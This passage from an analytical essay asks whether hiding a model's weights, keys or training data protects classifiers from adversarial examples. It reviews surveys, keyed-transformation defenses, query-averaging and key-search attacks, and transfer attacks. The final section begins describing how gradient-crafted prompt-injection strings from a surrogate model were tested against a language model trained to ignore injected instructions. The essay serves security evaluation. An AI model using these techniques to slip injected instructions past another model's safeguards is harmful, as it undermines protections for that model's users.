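| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 | 9 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 | 16 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 | 10 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – | – |
| No reply | 19.1% | – | – |

Companies tended to allow very few queries or any number, while most of the evasion papers needed between 100 and 1,000. The first two rows add up to 52.0% of the sample, or 64% of those who answered the question. Nine of the eleven evasion attacks need more queries than any of these systems allows. The eight attacks that need 100 to 1,000 queries would certainly fit within the limits of 24.1% of the sample, and perhaps within those of another 4.8%. (The paper also gives 48.1% as the share of models that outsiders could not query, so the 36.5% in the first row is uncertain.)

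This is the best numerical support for the view that restricted access protects, but it relies on practitioners' reports about their own systems. Grosse and colleagues note that they could learn only about channels the practitioners knew of, and that the real threat may be higher. A respondent who doesn't know that a former colleague has a copy of the weights will answer in good faith that nobody outside the company can access them. The questionnaire also grouped clients with employees as people within the company, so a firm with thousands of paying customers could report that third parties have no access, even though an attacker can become a customer.

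The limits may also have little to do with security. Grosse and colleagues found no statistically significant relationship between three measures of access (the number of queries, access to the weights and access to the outputs) and the respondent's knowledge of AI security, the size of the company or several other factors. They suggest that the business model or the application might explain the differences, and warn against basing security assessments on settings that a company can change. For example, a company may raise a limit of 50 queries to 50,000 at a customer's request.

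According to Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, which summarises Swire's 2006 article, the incentive to disclose a system depends separately on how disclosure affects security and how it affects competition. A company may hide its model's weights because of its rivals, so hiding them is weak evidence that the company considers secrecy a good defense.

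The survey also doesn't distinguish between score-based and decision-based attacks. Grosse and colleagues had planned to ask whether companies withheld confidence scores, but dropped the question because it didn't suit all the kinds of AI in their sample. The 34.6% may therefore include both filters that return a score to four decimal places and filters that return only "blocked" or "allowed".

The sample also limits how far these percentages apply. Grosse and colleagues put the margin of error at about 6%, but that calculation assumes a random sample, and they recruited through personal contacts, social media and online communities. Most respondents were in Europe or North America. More than half worked with inputs of 10 to 1,000 values, whereas the colour picture in the earlier example has 150,528.

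The survey also took place only months after ChatGPT's release, and the researchers excluded people who said they worked only with such tools. Anyone can open an account with a public chatbot and send it far more than 100 messages. As companies have moved more of their work to these services, the 2023 figures may now overstate how closed AI systems are.

### Which attacks remain

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) advises most companies against paying for robust models because attackers have limited access. Benaroch is at Syracuse University. Raff works at CrowdStrike, which sells security software, and did the research at the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, where Farris works. Both firms have a commercial interest in how much protection their customers think they need.

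Their argument begins with a comparison of errors. Let $A$ be the accuracy of an ordinary model, $z$ the accuracy a company gives up by switching to a robust one, and $p$ the fraction of inputs that are attacks. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds and that the robust model does as well on attacks as on other inputs. If all errors cost the same, the two models break even when

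$$z = Ap$$

If an ordinary model is 95% accurate and attacks make up 1% of inputs, a robust model has to be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth using. In Bunzel's comparison of CIFAR-10 models, the ordinary model's accuracy $A$ is 99.5%, and the robust model's accuracy is lower by $z$, which is 5.9 percentage points. The robust model would be worth using only if at least about 5.9% of inputs, or one in seventeen, were attacks. This calculation leaves out training, which Raff and colleagues say can take 100 to over 1,000 times as much computation for a robust model as for an ordinary one.

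The result changes if a successful attack costs more than an ordinary mistake. With $c_a$ for the cost of an error that an attacker causes and $c_n$ for the cost of any other error, the same assumptions give

$$c_a\,p\,(A-z) = c_n\,(1-p)\,z$$

If an attacker's success costs 100 times as much as an ordinary error, the robust image model breaks even with the ordinary one when about one upload in 1,600 is an attack. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that the costs can differ by orders of magnitude. A borrower who receives a loan by mistake may return the money, voluntarily or under a court order, but a fraudster may already have moved it abroad. Under the formula, the choice between the two models therefore depends on $p$ and $c_a$, which few operators know. Raff and colleagues recommend auditing a random sample of the model's decisions to narrow down $p$.

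Access affects the calculation through $p$, because a company that hides its model expects fewer attacks. Raff and colleagues rated three types of attack at three levels of access. Poisoning means tampering with the training data. Inversion means recovering the training data or the model itself, so it includes model extraction.

| | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Poisoning** | Unrealistic | Unrealistic | Impractical |
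| **Inversion and model extraction** | Solvable | Solvable | Impractical |
| **Evasion** | Realistic | Realistic | Impractical |

"Impractical" attacks require so much information that getting it would cost the attacker too much. "Unrealistic" attacks are unlikely unless the company is negligent. Companies can deal with "solvable" attacks using measures other than a robust model. "Realistic" attacks have a reasonable chance of success, and Raff and colleagues say a robust model would be an important defense against them.

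The table therefore supports only part of the case for hidden models. Raff and colleagues think that hiding the weights prevents white-box evasion but that evasion through queries remains a threat. They suggest reducing that threat by making access harder, for example by requiring a credit card to sign up. They also suggest adding hand-written rules and retraining the model every few months so that attacks become outdated.

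They rate white-box evasion as impractical because anyone who knows that much about a company's systems probably has an easier way to do harm. Someone who can get into a hospital's computers and alter a scan so that a model misdiagnoses cancer could more easily change the patient's record. This argument is convincing for the hospital, where the intruder can write to the system, but less so for the image filter. If an employee leaks the filter's weights, someone who downloads them still can't mark his own picture as approved, so altering it may be his best option.

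The entries in the table are the researchers' judgments. Their strict definition of white-box access includes a copy of the training data, which an attacker doesn't need to compute a gradient. Someone who steals only the weights therefore has less than the researchers assume, but enough for the attack.

As evidence that missing information matters, Raff and colleagues cite research in which attacks with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for white-box attacks. A low success rate protects the filter mainly when the operator also limits attempts. If a third of altered pictures got through and each result were independent, someone who uploaded ten would have a 98% chance of getting at least one past the filter. Real results are probably correlated, which would lower that figure.

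Raff and colleagues concede that robust models are most useful in two situations. One is software that a company ships to its users, such as the antivirus product Cylance, since a motivated user can take it apart to get white-box access. The other is a system whose data attackers have already stolen. A face recognition service, for instance, exposed its code and training data through a misconfigured web service. The concession about shipped software goes against CrowdStrike's commercial interest, because its own products run on customers' machines.

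They also advise governments, banks and companies whose models go into other firms' products to take adversarial attacks seriously. They expect the risk to everyone else to grow, because as a company improves its ordinary security, other ways of breaking in become harder, until an adversarial attack is the easiest one left.

### What real attackers do

If hiding models works, few real attackers should be using gradients, and the available reports fit this. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) examined three real-world case studies and reviewed recent adversarial machine learning papers from leading security conferences. They concluded that real attackers use simple tactics against systems that rely on machine learning, and that security practitioners have therefore not prioritized defenses against adversarial examples. *Evasion Adversarial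 Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues could not identify anyone who computes gradients to craft attacks in the real world.

Network intrusion detectors, which watch traffic for signs of a break-in, show why attackers might rarely have gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that a real attacker lacks the detector's gradients and that operators don't design such systems for outsiders to query. The attacker also can't change traffic as freely as an image's pixels, because the features the detector measures depend on one another.

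Another possible explanation for the absence of gradient attacks is that attackers have never needed gradients. Raff and colleagues describe a fraud against a Chinese government tax office that checked identities by face recognition. The attackers stole people's photographs, used deepfake software to make them respond like a live person, and obtained $77 million by submitting invoices under those identities. They didn't need the model's weights, so keeping the model secret would not have stopped them. *A No-Defense Defense* likewise treats blind changes, which require no queries or knowledge of the model, as the most practical attacks on intrusion detectors. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) found that attackers have methods other than adversarial examples. To the extent that attackers prefer such methods, hiding the model prevents an attack that few of them would have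 used.

An attacker can also search for an adversarial example without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) tests an attack that uses the gradient to choose which parts of a file to change, then tries a number of candidates. The paper describes how someone without the gradient could do much the same thing more slowly, by picking changes at random and keeping whichever works best. An operator who sees no gradient attacks may still be facing this slower kind.

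Few reports of attacks may also mean that few people notice or report them. When a violent picture gets past the filter, the company sees an ordinary approved upload. Suppose that attackers succeed 100 times and that each success has a 1% chance of becoming public. The probability that none does is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

Grosse and colleagues asked practitioners how detectable attacks are, but discarded the answers as uninformative because they clustered around the middle of a 100-point scale. The cash machine processors Anderson described went a long time without a published attack, but that did not mean they were secure.

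Raff and colleagues' survey of cases has a similar gap. They drew mainly on a public list kept by the research organisation MITRE, and left out attacks carried out without machine learning and those with no further documentation. Several of the eight remaining cases were demonstrations by researchers. In another, outsiders built a copy of Proofpoint's spam filter and used it to evade the original. Raff and colleagues considered the risk low because other parts of the filtering system still worked.

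Comparing hosted models with similar models that companies ship to users would better test whether hiding a model protects it. If criminals used gradients against the shipped models and simple tactics against the hosted ones, secrecy would be part of the reason. The Cylance case doesn't settle this, because the people who found the weakness reported it to the company. They showed what someone with the product could do, but criminals with the same product may still prefer an easier method.

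## The middle position: publish the design, keep a small secret

Since 2018, several research groups have tried to split a classifier into a public design and a small random key, as cryptographers do with a cipher. If this worked, the company behind the image filter could publish the filter's design, let anyone test it, and still deny attackers a useful gradient.

### A key in front of the classifier

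Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018), in *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, put a keyed transformation between the picture and the classifier. In their experiments the key chooses an order in which to shuffle the pixels. With the key (3, 1, 4, 2), a picture of four pixels (10, 200, 30, 90) becomes (30, 10, 90, 200). The developer draws a key at random, shuffles every training picture with it, and trains an ordinary classifier on the shuffled pictures. The system later shuffles each uploaded picture with the same key before classifying it. If $P_k$ is the shuffle and $g$ the classifier trained behind it, the whole system computes

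$$f_k(x) = g\big(P_k(x)\big)$$

The attacker knows the architecture and the type of transformation, has the training and test pictures, and can see the label of any picture he submits, but he doesn't have the key. Suppose he works out that raising the value in the second position would help him. He doesn't know that the second position holds the first pixel, so he can't tell which pixel of his own picture to change.

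Shuffling moves pixel values around without altering them, so for any two pictures

$$\max_i \big|P_k(x')_i - P_k(x)_i\big| = \max_i \big|x'_i - x_i\big|$$

Every adversarial example for $g$ therefore corresponds to one for $f_k$ that is just as close to its original input, so the key hides adversarial examples without removing any.

Taran and colleagues also assume that the system runs on a protected server or chip, where the attacker can't observe its internal results and parameters. This is a large assumption to add to a small secret, but the defense needs it. Their pictures are 28 by 28 pixels, which can be shuffled in about $10^{1930}$ ways. But an attacker who could read the shuffled output could work out the shuffle with only two pictures, by giving each pixel its own pair of brightness values, one in each picture, and seeing where each pair ended up.

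The experiments used two sets of small greyscale images, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing. On the digits, a strong gradient attack by Carlini and Wagner raised the ordinary classifier's error rate to between 99.99% and 100%, depending on which distance measure the attack used. The keyed classifier's error rate under the same attack was between 8.64% and 14.53%. On unaltered digits, the key raised the error rate from 1% to 3%.

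These figures probably overstate how well the defense works. Taran and colleagues appear to have computed the altered pictures on the ordinary classifier and then passed them to the keyed one. Carlini and Wagner's attack looks for the smallest alteration that works, which leaves little margin for it to work on a different model too. A cruder attack that takes a single step along the gradient caused more errors on the keyed classifier, at rates of 18.00% on digits and 27.50% on clothing. The attacker in their threat model can also see labels, so he could have used an attack that needs no gradient. They left such attacks to future work.

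Replacing the key means training a new classifier. They propose a separate key for each system, so that every self-driving car, for example, would have its own classifier. They acknowledge that this complicates training.

### Guessing the key

Shuffling a whole picture destroys the patterns that a classifier relies on. AprilPyone and Kiya (2020), in *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense*, reported that a classifier behind such a shuffle got only 65.16% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures right, and 9.99% on ImageNet. Their own method divides the picture into small square blocks and transforms the values within each block, using the same key for every block. A block of 4 by 4 pixels in three colours contains 48 values. They tried three transformations:

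- Pixel Shuffling changes the order of the 48 values.
- Bit Flipping replaces half of them, chosen by the key, with their negatives, so that a value $v$ becomes $255 - v$.
- FFX Encryption replaces half of them with numbers from a table that a cipher generates.

With FFX Encryption and blocks of this size, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 92.30% on unaltered pictures and 91.48% under a gradient attack that could change each pixel value by up to 8. The attacker had the weights and knew the algorithm but had to use his own key in place of the secret one. A classifier trained with a fast form of adversarial training scored 46.44% under the same attack, but it had no secret, so its attacker had the correct model.

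AprilPyone and Kiya cite Carlini and colleagues' two tests for a secret and argue that their key passes, since the developer can replace it by retraining and nobody can extract it from the model. Their own experiments contradict the second claim for Bit Flipping. Its key picks 24 of the 48 positions, which allows about $3.2 \times 10^{13}$ keys. Searching at random, with up to 20,000 queries for a single picture, gave keys that were nearly useless. The researchers then tried a search that improves one guess step by step:

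1. Start with a random key and measure the model's accuracy on 128 pictures transformed with it.
2. Swap two entries of the key and keep the swap if accuracy improves.
3. Go through all pairs of entries in this way, ten times over.

There are 1,128 pairs, so the search tests at most 11,280 swaps. A gradient attack using the resulting key succeeded on 77.76% of the pictures. (In a second attack, the adversary alters the transformed picture and then reverses the transformation. The paper's text describes its success rate as very low, but its table gives 78.22% for Bit Flipping.)

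The search works because a nearly correct key is nearly as good as the correct one. If 40 of the 48 entries are right, most values reach the classifier in the right form, so accuracy rises and the attacker can tell he is getting closer. With a well-designed cipher, decrypting with even one wrong bit in the key produces gibberish, so the attacker can't tell when he is close.

The same search reached only 3.70% against Pixel Shuffling and 3.27% against FFX Encryption. The attacker needs the weights for this search, because he has to run the model with keys he chooses. The designers' failure with one simple search is weak evidence that no better one exists. *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations* describes one alternative.

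In this 2022 paper, the attacker uses the stolen classifier as it is and, instead of looking for the key, trains a stand-in for the unknown transformation until the two together classify pictures correctly. He then computes gradients through both. Against the paper's own keyed defense, this attack found adversarial examples more often than the other methods tried.

The number of possible keys also says little about how well a defense works. AprilPyone and Kiya tested Bit Flipping with four block sizes against an attacker who had the weights and simply used a wrong key:

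| Block size | Possible keys | Success of the gradient attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 924 | 9.62% |
| 4 × 4 | 3 × 10^13 | 4.64% |
| 8 × 8 | 4 × 10^56 | 84.34% |
| 16 × 16 | 4 × 10^229 | 98.98% |

The largest blocks allow far more keys than AES has, but an attacker hardly needs the right one. A wrong key seldom works with the smallest blocks, but there are only 924 keys, so the attacker can try them all.

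### Attacks that ignore the key

A keyed filter applies the key to every picture it receives, so an attacker who uploads pictures doesn't have to. If he can see scores, he can run a score-based attack just as he would against a filter with no key.

AprilPyone and Kiya assumed that the attacker never sees the model's output under the correct key. In their query attacks, he submits images with a key of his own. This setup could describe a service whose customers each hold a key, but not an image filter open to the public. The following month, *Ensemble of Models Trained by Key-based Transformed Images for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) acknowledged that attacks without gradients can succeed without the key when the output is visible, and proposed a vote among models with different keys.

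Iijima, Shiota and Kiya (2024) measured how serious the problem is in *A Random Ensemble of Encrypted Vision Transformers for Adversarially Robust Defense*. They used Pixel Shuffling in front of a vision transformer, an image classifier that also processes pictures in blocks. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the attacker can change each pixel value by up to 8. Square Attack is a score-based attack that makes random changes to square patches and keeps those that help.

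| Model | Unaltered pictures | Gradient attack without the keys | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No key | 99.03% | 0.00% | 0.85% |
| One key | 97.69% | 93.78% | 0.43% |
| Four keyed models, averaged | 98.27% | 98.24% | 1.54% |
| Four keyed models, random selection | 98.20% | 98.22% | 76.50% |

A single key stops the gradient attack almost completely but does nothing against Square Attack. Averaging four keyed models hardly helps. So a fixed key may protect the filter from someone who has stolen the weights but not the key, while leaving it vulnerable to any patient user who can see scores.

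A fixed key has one advantage over plain weights as a secret. After a leak, retraining with a new key may protect the model more than ordinary retraining would, because adversarial examples seem to transfer poorly between models with different keys. Those that AprilPyone and Kiya computed on a substitute model with another key succeeded at most 6.41% of the time. The company still has to pay for the retraining, and the new key is no better than the old one against Square Attack.

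### Fresh randomness and averaging

The system in the last row of the table, by Iijima and colleagues, adds a different kind of secret. For each query, it picks three or four of its four models at random and averages their outputs. The same picture can therefore get a different score each time, which disrupts attacks that compare one score with the next. This secret passes both of Carlini and colleagues' tests because the system makes a new choice for every query. But an attacker who can average out the random choices doesn't need to know them.

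Suppose the image filter adds fresh random noise to every score, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Darkening a patch of sky lowers the true score from 0.83 to 0.81. If the attacker uploads each version once, the noise in the difference has a standard deviation of $0.05\sqrt{2} \approx 0.07$, more than three times the 0.02 change he is trying to detect. He will judge correctly whether darkening helps only about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if he guessed.

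He can upload each version $n$ times and compare the averages. The standard deviation of the difference falls to

$$0.05\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

With $n = 100$ this is about 0.007, and he will be right 99.8% of the time. If he does the same for other patches, he learns which ones to darken and which to lighten, which gives him a usable direction. The noise has raised the number of uploads per comparison from 2 to 200, but it hasn't removed the filter's weakness. If the company doubles the noise, the attacker needs four times as many uploads for the same confidence, and honest users get less reliable scores.

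An attacker can average out noise in the labels in much the same way. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues, 2018) mentions a filter that returns the correct prediction with probability 0.8. If each answer is independent, an attacker who uploads a picture 15 times and takes the majority verdict learns the filter's real answer more than 99% of the time, while honest users who upload once get a wrong answer one time in five.

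Someone with the weights doesn't need uploads. He makes his own random draws $r_1, \dots, r_n$ and averages the gradients:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x f(x; r_i)$$

Averaging over draws works when the attacker's draws come from the same distribution as the defender's. AprilPyone and Kiya tried it with 30 keys and succeeded at most 5.24% of the time, but their defense used one fixed key that the attacker didn't have, so the attack averaged over wrong keys. The result is evidence about fixed keys, but it is little evidence about defenses that make a new draw each time.

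Averaging looks especially promising against the random selection of models. Let $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ be the four models' outputs for some picture. The attacker can see at most five different answers: four averages of three models, and one of all four. If the system chooses among the groups of three with equal probability, their average is

$$\frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{a+b+c}{3}+\frac{a+b+d}{3}+\frac{a+c+d}{3}+\frac{b+c+d}{3}\right)=\frac{a+b+c+d}{4}$$

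This is the output of the fixed ensemble in the table's third row, which Square Attack reduced to 1.54%. The 76.50% in the last row comes from the standard Square Attack, which doesn't repeat queries and average the results. An attacker who did that should get much closer to 1.54%, but would need several uploads per step.

This design still depends on secret keys. *Enhanced Security against Adversarial Examples Using a Random Ensemble* (2023) tested a similar system with four keyed models. When the attacker knew all the keys, a gradient attack succeeded about as often against random selection as against the fixed ensemble. The attack failed when the attacker knew one key or none, so the system could tolerate a single leaked key. Randomness can also interfere with other defenses. *A cryptographic approach to black box adversarial machine learning* (2019) found random ensembles promising against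 transfer attacks but noted that its construction doesn't work with standard methods of robust training.

### Hiding which features matter

Sethi and colleagues propose instead keeping secret which input features are informative. They assume that attackers will eventually get past any classifier, so the operator should also prepare to notice attacks and recover from them.

A spam filter might have 40 features that help tell spam from legitimate mail. If it uses all 40, a spammer has to imitate legitimate mail closely on every one of them. This takes him longer, but once he succeeds, the operator can neither pick out his messages nor train a new filter to do so. If the filter uses only 20, the spammer gets through sooner. But he has had no reason to imitate legitimate mail on the other 20, so the operator can use those to detect the attack and train a replacement.

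The operator can replace this secret fairly easily while he has unused features left, since he already has the data. A spammer can learn part of the secret from the filter's answers. If he changes a feature many times without affecting the verdict, he can guess that the filter ignores it. He still doesn't know what legitimate mail looks like on that feature, but he can find out by studying his own inbox. The method should work better where attackers can't easily collect legitimate examples, as with a bank's record of honest transactions. Even there, it makes the first successful attack easier, though it gives the operator a better chance of recovering.

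### A fixed public rule on shared hardware

*ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs* (October 2026) shows what happens when a defense has neither a key nor fresh randomness. It concerns chips whose circuits customers can reprogram. If two customers share a chip, one can measure small voltage drops caused by the other's computations. The drops depend on how many ones there are in the binary form of each pixel value. For example, 127 has seven ones and 128 has one. The attacker uses an image classifier to try to work out from these counts what the other customer's picture shows, and isn't trying to make that customer's model misclassify it.

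The defense replaces every pixel value according to a fixed table before the owner's model processes the picture. Each replacement changes the number of ones by one and moves the value itself by up to 30, 60 or 90. The researchers tested five architectures in software on 50,000 ImageNet pictures. These are the results at the strongest setting:

| Architecture | Owner, no defense | Owner, with defense | Attacker, unaware of defense | Attacker, retrained |
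|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 72.4% | 2.4% | 52.9% | 54.7% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 79.3% | 5.8% | 58.8% | 62.0% |
| MobileNet V3 Large | 74.1% | 14.4% | 48.4% | 54.1% |
| ViT-L/16 | 79.7% | 23.5% | 45.5% | 56.5% |
| ConvNeXt Large | 84.1% | 49.8% | 66.6% | 71.5% |

In every row the attacker recognises the owner's pictures better than the owner does, even before retraining. The owner's models were not retrained, and retraining would probably recover some of their lost accuracy. At the two weaker settings the defense barely affected even the unaware attacker, and retraining slightly lowered the accuracy of two of the five attacking models.

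The researchers don't claim security against an adaptive attacker, but they suggest drawing a new secret pattern for each picture so that the attacker has no fixed rule to train against. That would probably help, but averaging could weaken this defense too. The paper mentions overcoming noise by combining measurements from repeated runs on the same image, as might happen with video.

The attack is not yet practical. Amazon currently gives each of these chips to one customer at a time, and the hardware tests of this version of the attack covered only nine pictures, with the owner's circuit slowed down to make measurement easier. Even so, the defense failed in software under conditions that its designers chose.

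### What a cipher key has that these keys lack

Shannon proved in 1949 that a cipher can be perfectly secret if its key is random, at least as long as the message, and used only once. Even an enemy with unlimited computing power would learn nothing about the message from the ciphertext. Taran and colleagues borrow part of this condition when they ask for a key with at least as much randomness as the picture. But their classifier uses the same key for every picture, so Shannon's proof doesn't apply to it.

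Most ciphers in everyday use also reuse their keys, and nobody has proved that AES is unbreakable. People trust it because it has long withstood attack, even by someone who can choose messages and see them encrypted. Cryptographers have proved that breaking some other systems would require solving a mathematical problem that has no known fast solution despite long study. Neither Taran and colleagues nor AprilPyone and Kiya have a comparable proof that their keys are hard to guess. Both groups rely on the number of possible keys and on the failure of attacks that they mostly ran themselves.

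Even a proof that the key is hard to guess wouldn't be enough to show that the image filter is secure, because Square Attack reduced a keyed classifier to 0.43% accuracy without learning anything about the key. The company would need a proof that an attacker who sees the filter's answers can't find an adversarial example within the number of queries he can make. Whether that is true depends as much on the classifier and what its answers reveal as on the key.

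## Whether attacks built on a substitute model carry over

Square Attack defeated the keyed classifiers because the attacker could see their scores. An attacker who gets no output from the image filter has to rely on a transfer attack.

### Why two models make the same mistake

A gradient attack moves the picture a short distance in the direction that raises the surrogate's loss fastest. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, worked out how much this step raises the loss of the hidden target. Let $\hat g$ be the surrogate's gradient at the picture, $g$ the target's, and $\epsilon$ the length of the step, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. For small steps,

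$$\Delta \ell \approx \epsilon\,\frac{\hat g \cdot g}{\lVert \hat g\rVert} = \epsilon\,\lVert g\rVert\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. An attacker who has the target's weights can follow the target's own gradient, so for him $\theta$ is zero and the rise is $\epsilon\lVert g\rVert$. The cosine is therefore the fraction of the white-box effect that survives the transfer.

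Suppose that the filter gives a violent picture a score of 0.83. A common measure of loss is minus the natural logarithm of the score for the correct class, which here is 0.19. The service accepts the picture once the score falls below 0.5, where the loss is 0.69, so the attacker has to add about 0.5. If $\lVert g\rVert = 3$ and $\epsilon = 0.5$, a white-box attack adds 1.5, far more than he needs. With a surrogate, the result depends on the angle:

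- At 60° the cosine is 0.5, so the step adds 0.75. The score falls to 0.39 and the picture gets through.
- At 80° the cosine is 0.17, so the step adds only 0.26. The score falls to 0.64 and the filter still blocks the picture. The attacker would need a step almost twice as long.

Even an angle of 80° is much better than chance. In a space with 150,528 dimensions, one for each value in the earlier colour picture, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.003, and a random step of the same length would add roughly 0.004 to the loss. So a surrogate's gradient can be nearly perpendicular to the target's and still be very useful.

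When the limit applies to each pixel value separately, the attacker moves every value by $\epsilon$ in the direction given by the sign of the surrogate's gradient, and the rise becomes

$$\Delta\ell \approx \epsilon\sum_i \operatorname{sign}(\hat g_i)\,g_i$$

If the surrogate has the right sign for the pixels that account for 60% of the target's total sensitivity and the wrong sign for the rest, the attacker gets 20% of the white-box effect (60% − 40%).

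Hiding the filter affects only the angle, because the length of $g$ is a property of the filter itself. The owner can reduce that length by training the filter to respond more smoothly, whether or not anyone else has the weights.

The formula doesn't explain why separately trained models should have similar gradients, but experiments show they often do. Demontis and colleagues trained several kinds of classifier to tell handwritten eights from nines. They trained each target on 5,900 digits and each surrogate on 5,900 others, and the attacker sent the target no queries. The smaller the angle between the gradients, the closer the transfer attack came to the white-box one. Surrogates trained on only a fifth of their digits did about as well as those trained on all of them.

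Attacks built on simple surrogates, which training had restricted to smooth functions, transferred better on average than attacks built on complex ones. A complex model's loss has many small bumps that depend on its particular training examples, and an attack may exploit a bump that the target's loss doesn't have. Without the target's gradient, an attacker can't measure the angle between it and the surrogate's gradient, so secrecy leaves him unsure how well his surrogate will work. But he can still choose a simple surrogate and alter the input as much as the limit allows, instead of stopping at the smallest change that fools the surrogate.

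Even a target with no gradient can be vulnerable. Small transferred alterations also fooled random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. One tree classified a digit as an eight if a certain pixel exceeded 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. The forests resisted much better in a second experiment, on Android malware, where the attacker could add at most 30 of 5,000 yes-or-no features. This was rarely enough to change the votes of all the trees.

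### Early attacks on commercial services

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, tried transfer attacks on services from MetaMind, Amazon and Google. Each service trained a classifier on a customer's data and answered queries about new inputs without releasing the weights. The researchers uploaded a standard set of handwritten digits to each service, then trained surrogates on labels that the finished models returned. MetaMind's model misclassified 84.24% of the digits altered to fool its surrogate. Amazon's model misclassified 96.19% and Google's 88.94%, after only 800 queries to each.

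The surrogates didn't have to be good classifiers. One surrogate for MetaMind started from 100 digits that the researchers drew on a laptop trackpad, and it classified only 67% of ordinary test digits correctly. Still, MetaMind misclassified 78.72% of the digits altered using it. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports that adversarial examples also carry over between different kinds of model, such as neural networks, decision trees and support vector machines. The choice of surrogate made some difference. When Papernot and colleagues tried nine neural network architectures against a target of their own, the success rate at one setting ranged from 43% to 76% and was highest when the surrogate had the same architecture as the target.

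These attacks were easier than an attack on the image filter would be. The researchers could change each pixel value by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 77 out of 255, almost ten times the limit of 8. They also knew the training data, because they had uploaded it themselves. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) points out that the Google service in these experiments was meant for customers' own data, while Google's ready-made Cloud Vision service was trained on a large collection belonging to Google. So the experiments show that hiding the architecture and weights gave these models little protection, but they are weaker evidence about models whose training data is also secret.

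Papernot and colleagues also tested adversarial training on a digit classifier they ran themselves. The table shows the share of altered digits that fooled the classifier when the attacker took a single step along the target's own gradient, and when he used a surrogate's gradient instead.

| Largest change in training | Largest change in attack | Target's own gradient | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
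| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.12% | 38.54% |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.29% | 71.25% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.91% | 1.31% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.56% | 10.30% |

After training with changes of up to 0.15, the target was more vulnerable to attacks that used the surrogate's gradient than to attacks that used its own. The training had flattened the target's gradient around ordinary digits but left many adversarial examples slightly further away, and the surrogate's gradient still pointed towards them. Training with changes as large as the attacker's cut the transfer rate to 1.31%. Single-step attacks are weak, though, so a more thorough attack might have succeeded more often against that model.

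### Surrogates trained on different data

Companies often say what kind of model they use but rarely share their labelled data. In *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap*, Richards, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) objected that most transfer experiments nevertheless train the surrogate on exactly the same data as the target. Their example is a hospital system that estimates patients' pain from their faces. A patient who wants to fool it to get drugs can't query it, doesn't have its training pictures, and may not know which categories of pain it uses.

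To measure the effect, the researchers trained pairs of models on standard image datasets. Both models in a pair had the same architecture and the same number of training images, but the researchers varied how many classes the two shared and how many images of those classes they shared. The attacker could change each pixel value by up to 0.3 and saw no answers from the target. The researchers measured success by how much the target's accuracy fell. The table shows how success correlated with each kind of overlap. A positive number means that attacks tended to succeed more when the overlap was greater.

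| Picture set | Correlation with shared classes | Correlation with shared pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.66 | −0.43 |
| CIFAR-100 | −0.31 | 0.81 |
| Mini-ImageNet | 0.22 | 0.82 |

On CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet, which have 100 classes each, an attacker with fewer of the target's training images did much worse. This supports keeping training data private. But on CIFAR-10 the attack worked better when the substitute and target shared no images than when they shared all of them, and on CIFAR-100 it worked better when they shared fewer classes. Richards and colleagues couldn't explain these reversals. An operator therefore can't assume that keeping data private will protect a particular model, or estimate how much protection it would give.

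The attacker also has trouble predicting the outcome, since results varied more from run to run when the models had less in common. Richards and colleagues consider this a serious obstacle because their attacker gets only one chance, and a failure alerts the defender. That matches Swire's case of a first attempt, which fits the hospital patient better than someone who can keep uploading pictures until one gets through, and who may even benefit from variation between attempts.

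They also found that an attacker can reduce the uncertainty by hiding a random selection of the surrogate's classes at each step of the attack, computing the alteration, and averaging over 100 such selections. This keeps the alteration from relying on any one class that the target may not have. With this method, success depended very little on the number of shared classes and fell steadily as the proportion of shared pictures fell. An attacker can therefore estimate the lowest success rate he should expect by testing the case with the least overlap on his own models.

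Adversarial training gave less protection here than it usually does. On Mini-ImageNet, when the surrogate and target shared few classes and had both undergone a fast version of adversarial training, the target's accuracy under attack was up to 5.9 percentage points lower than when both were trained normally. Richards and colleagues suspect that adversarial training fits the defender's classes and data too closely to help against alterations computed on very different ones.

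### Related and unrelated language models

Whether an attack on a language model works at all can depend on how the surrogate is related to the target. *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025) describes a test with prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in text the model will process, such as a web page. The target was Meta-SecAlign-8B, a version of the open model Llama 3.1 with extra training to ignore such instructions. The researchers used gradients on a surrogate to find a string that made the surrogate follow injected instructions, then added the same string to the target's prompts.

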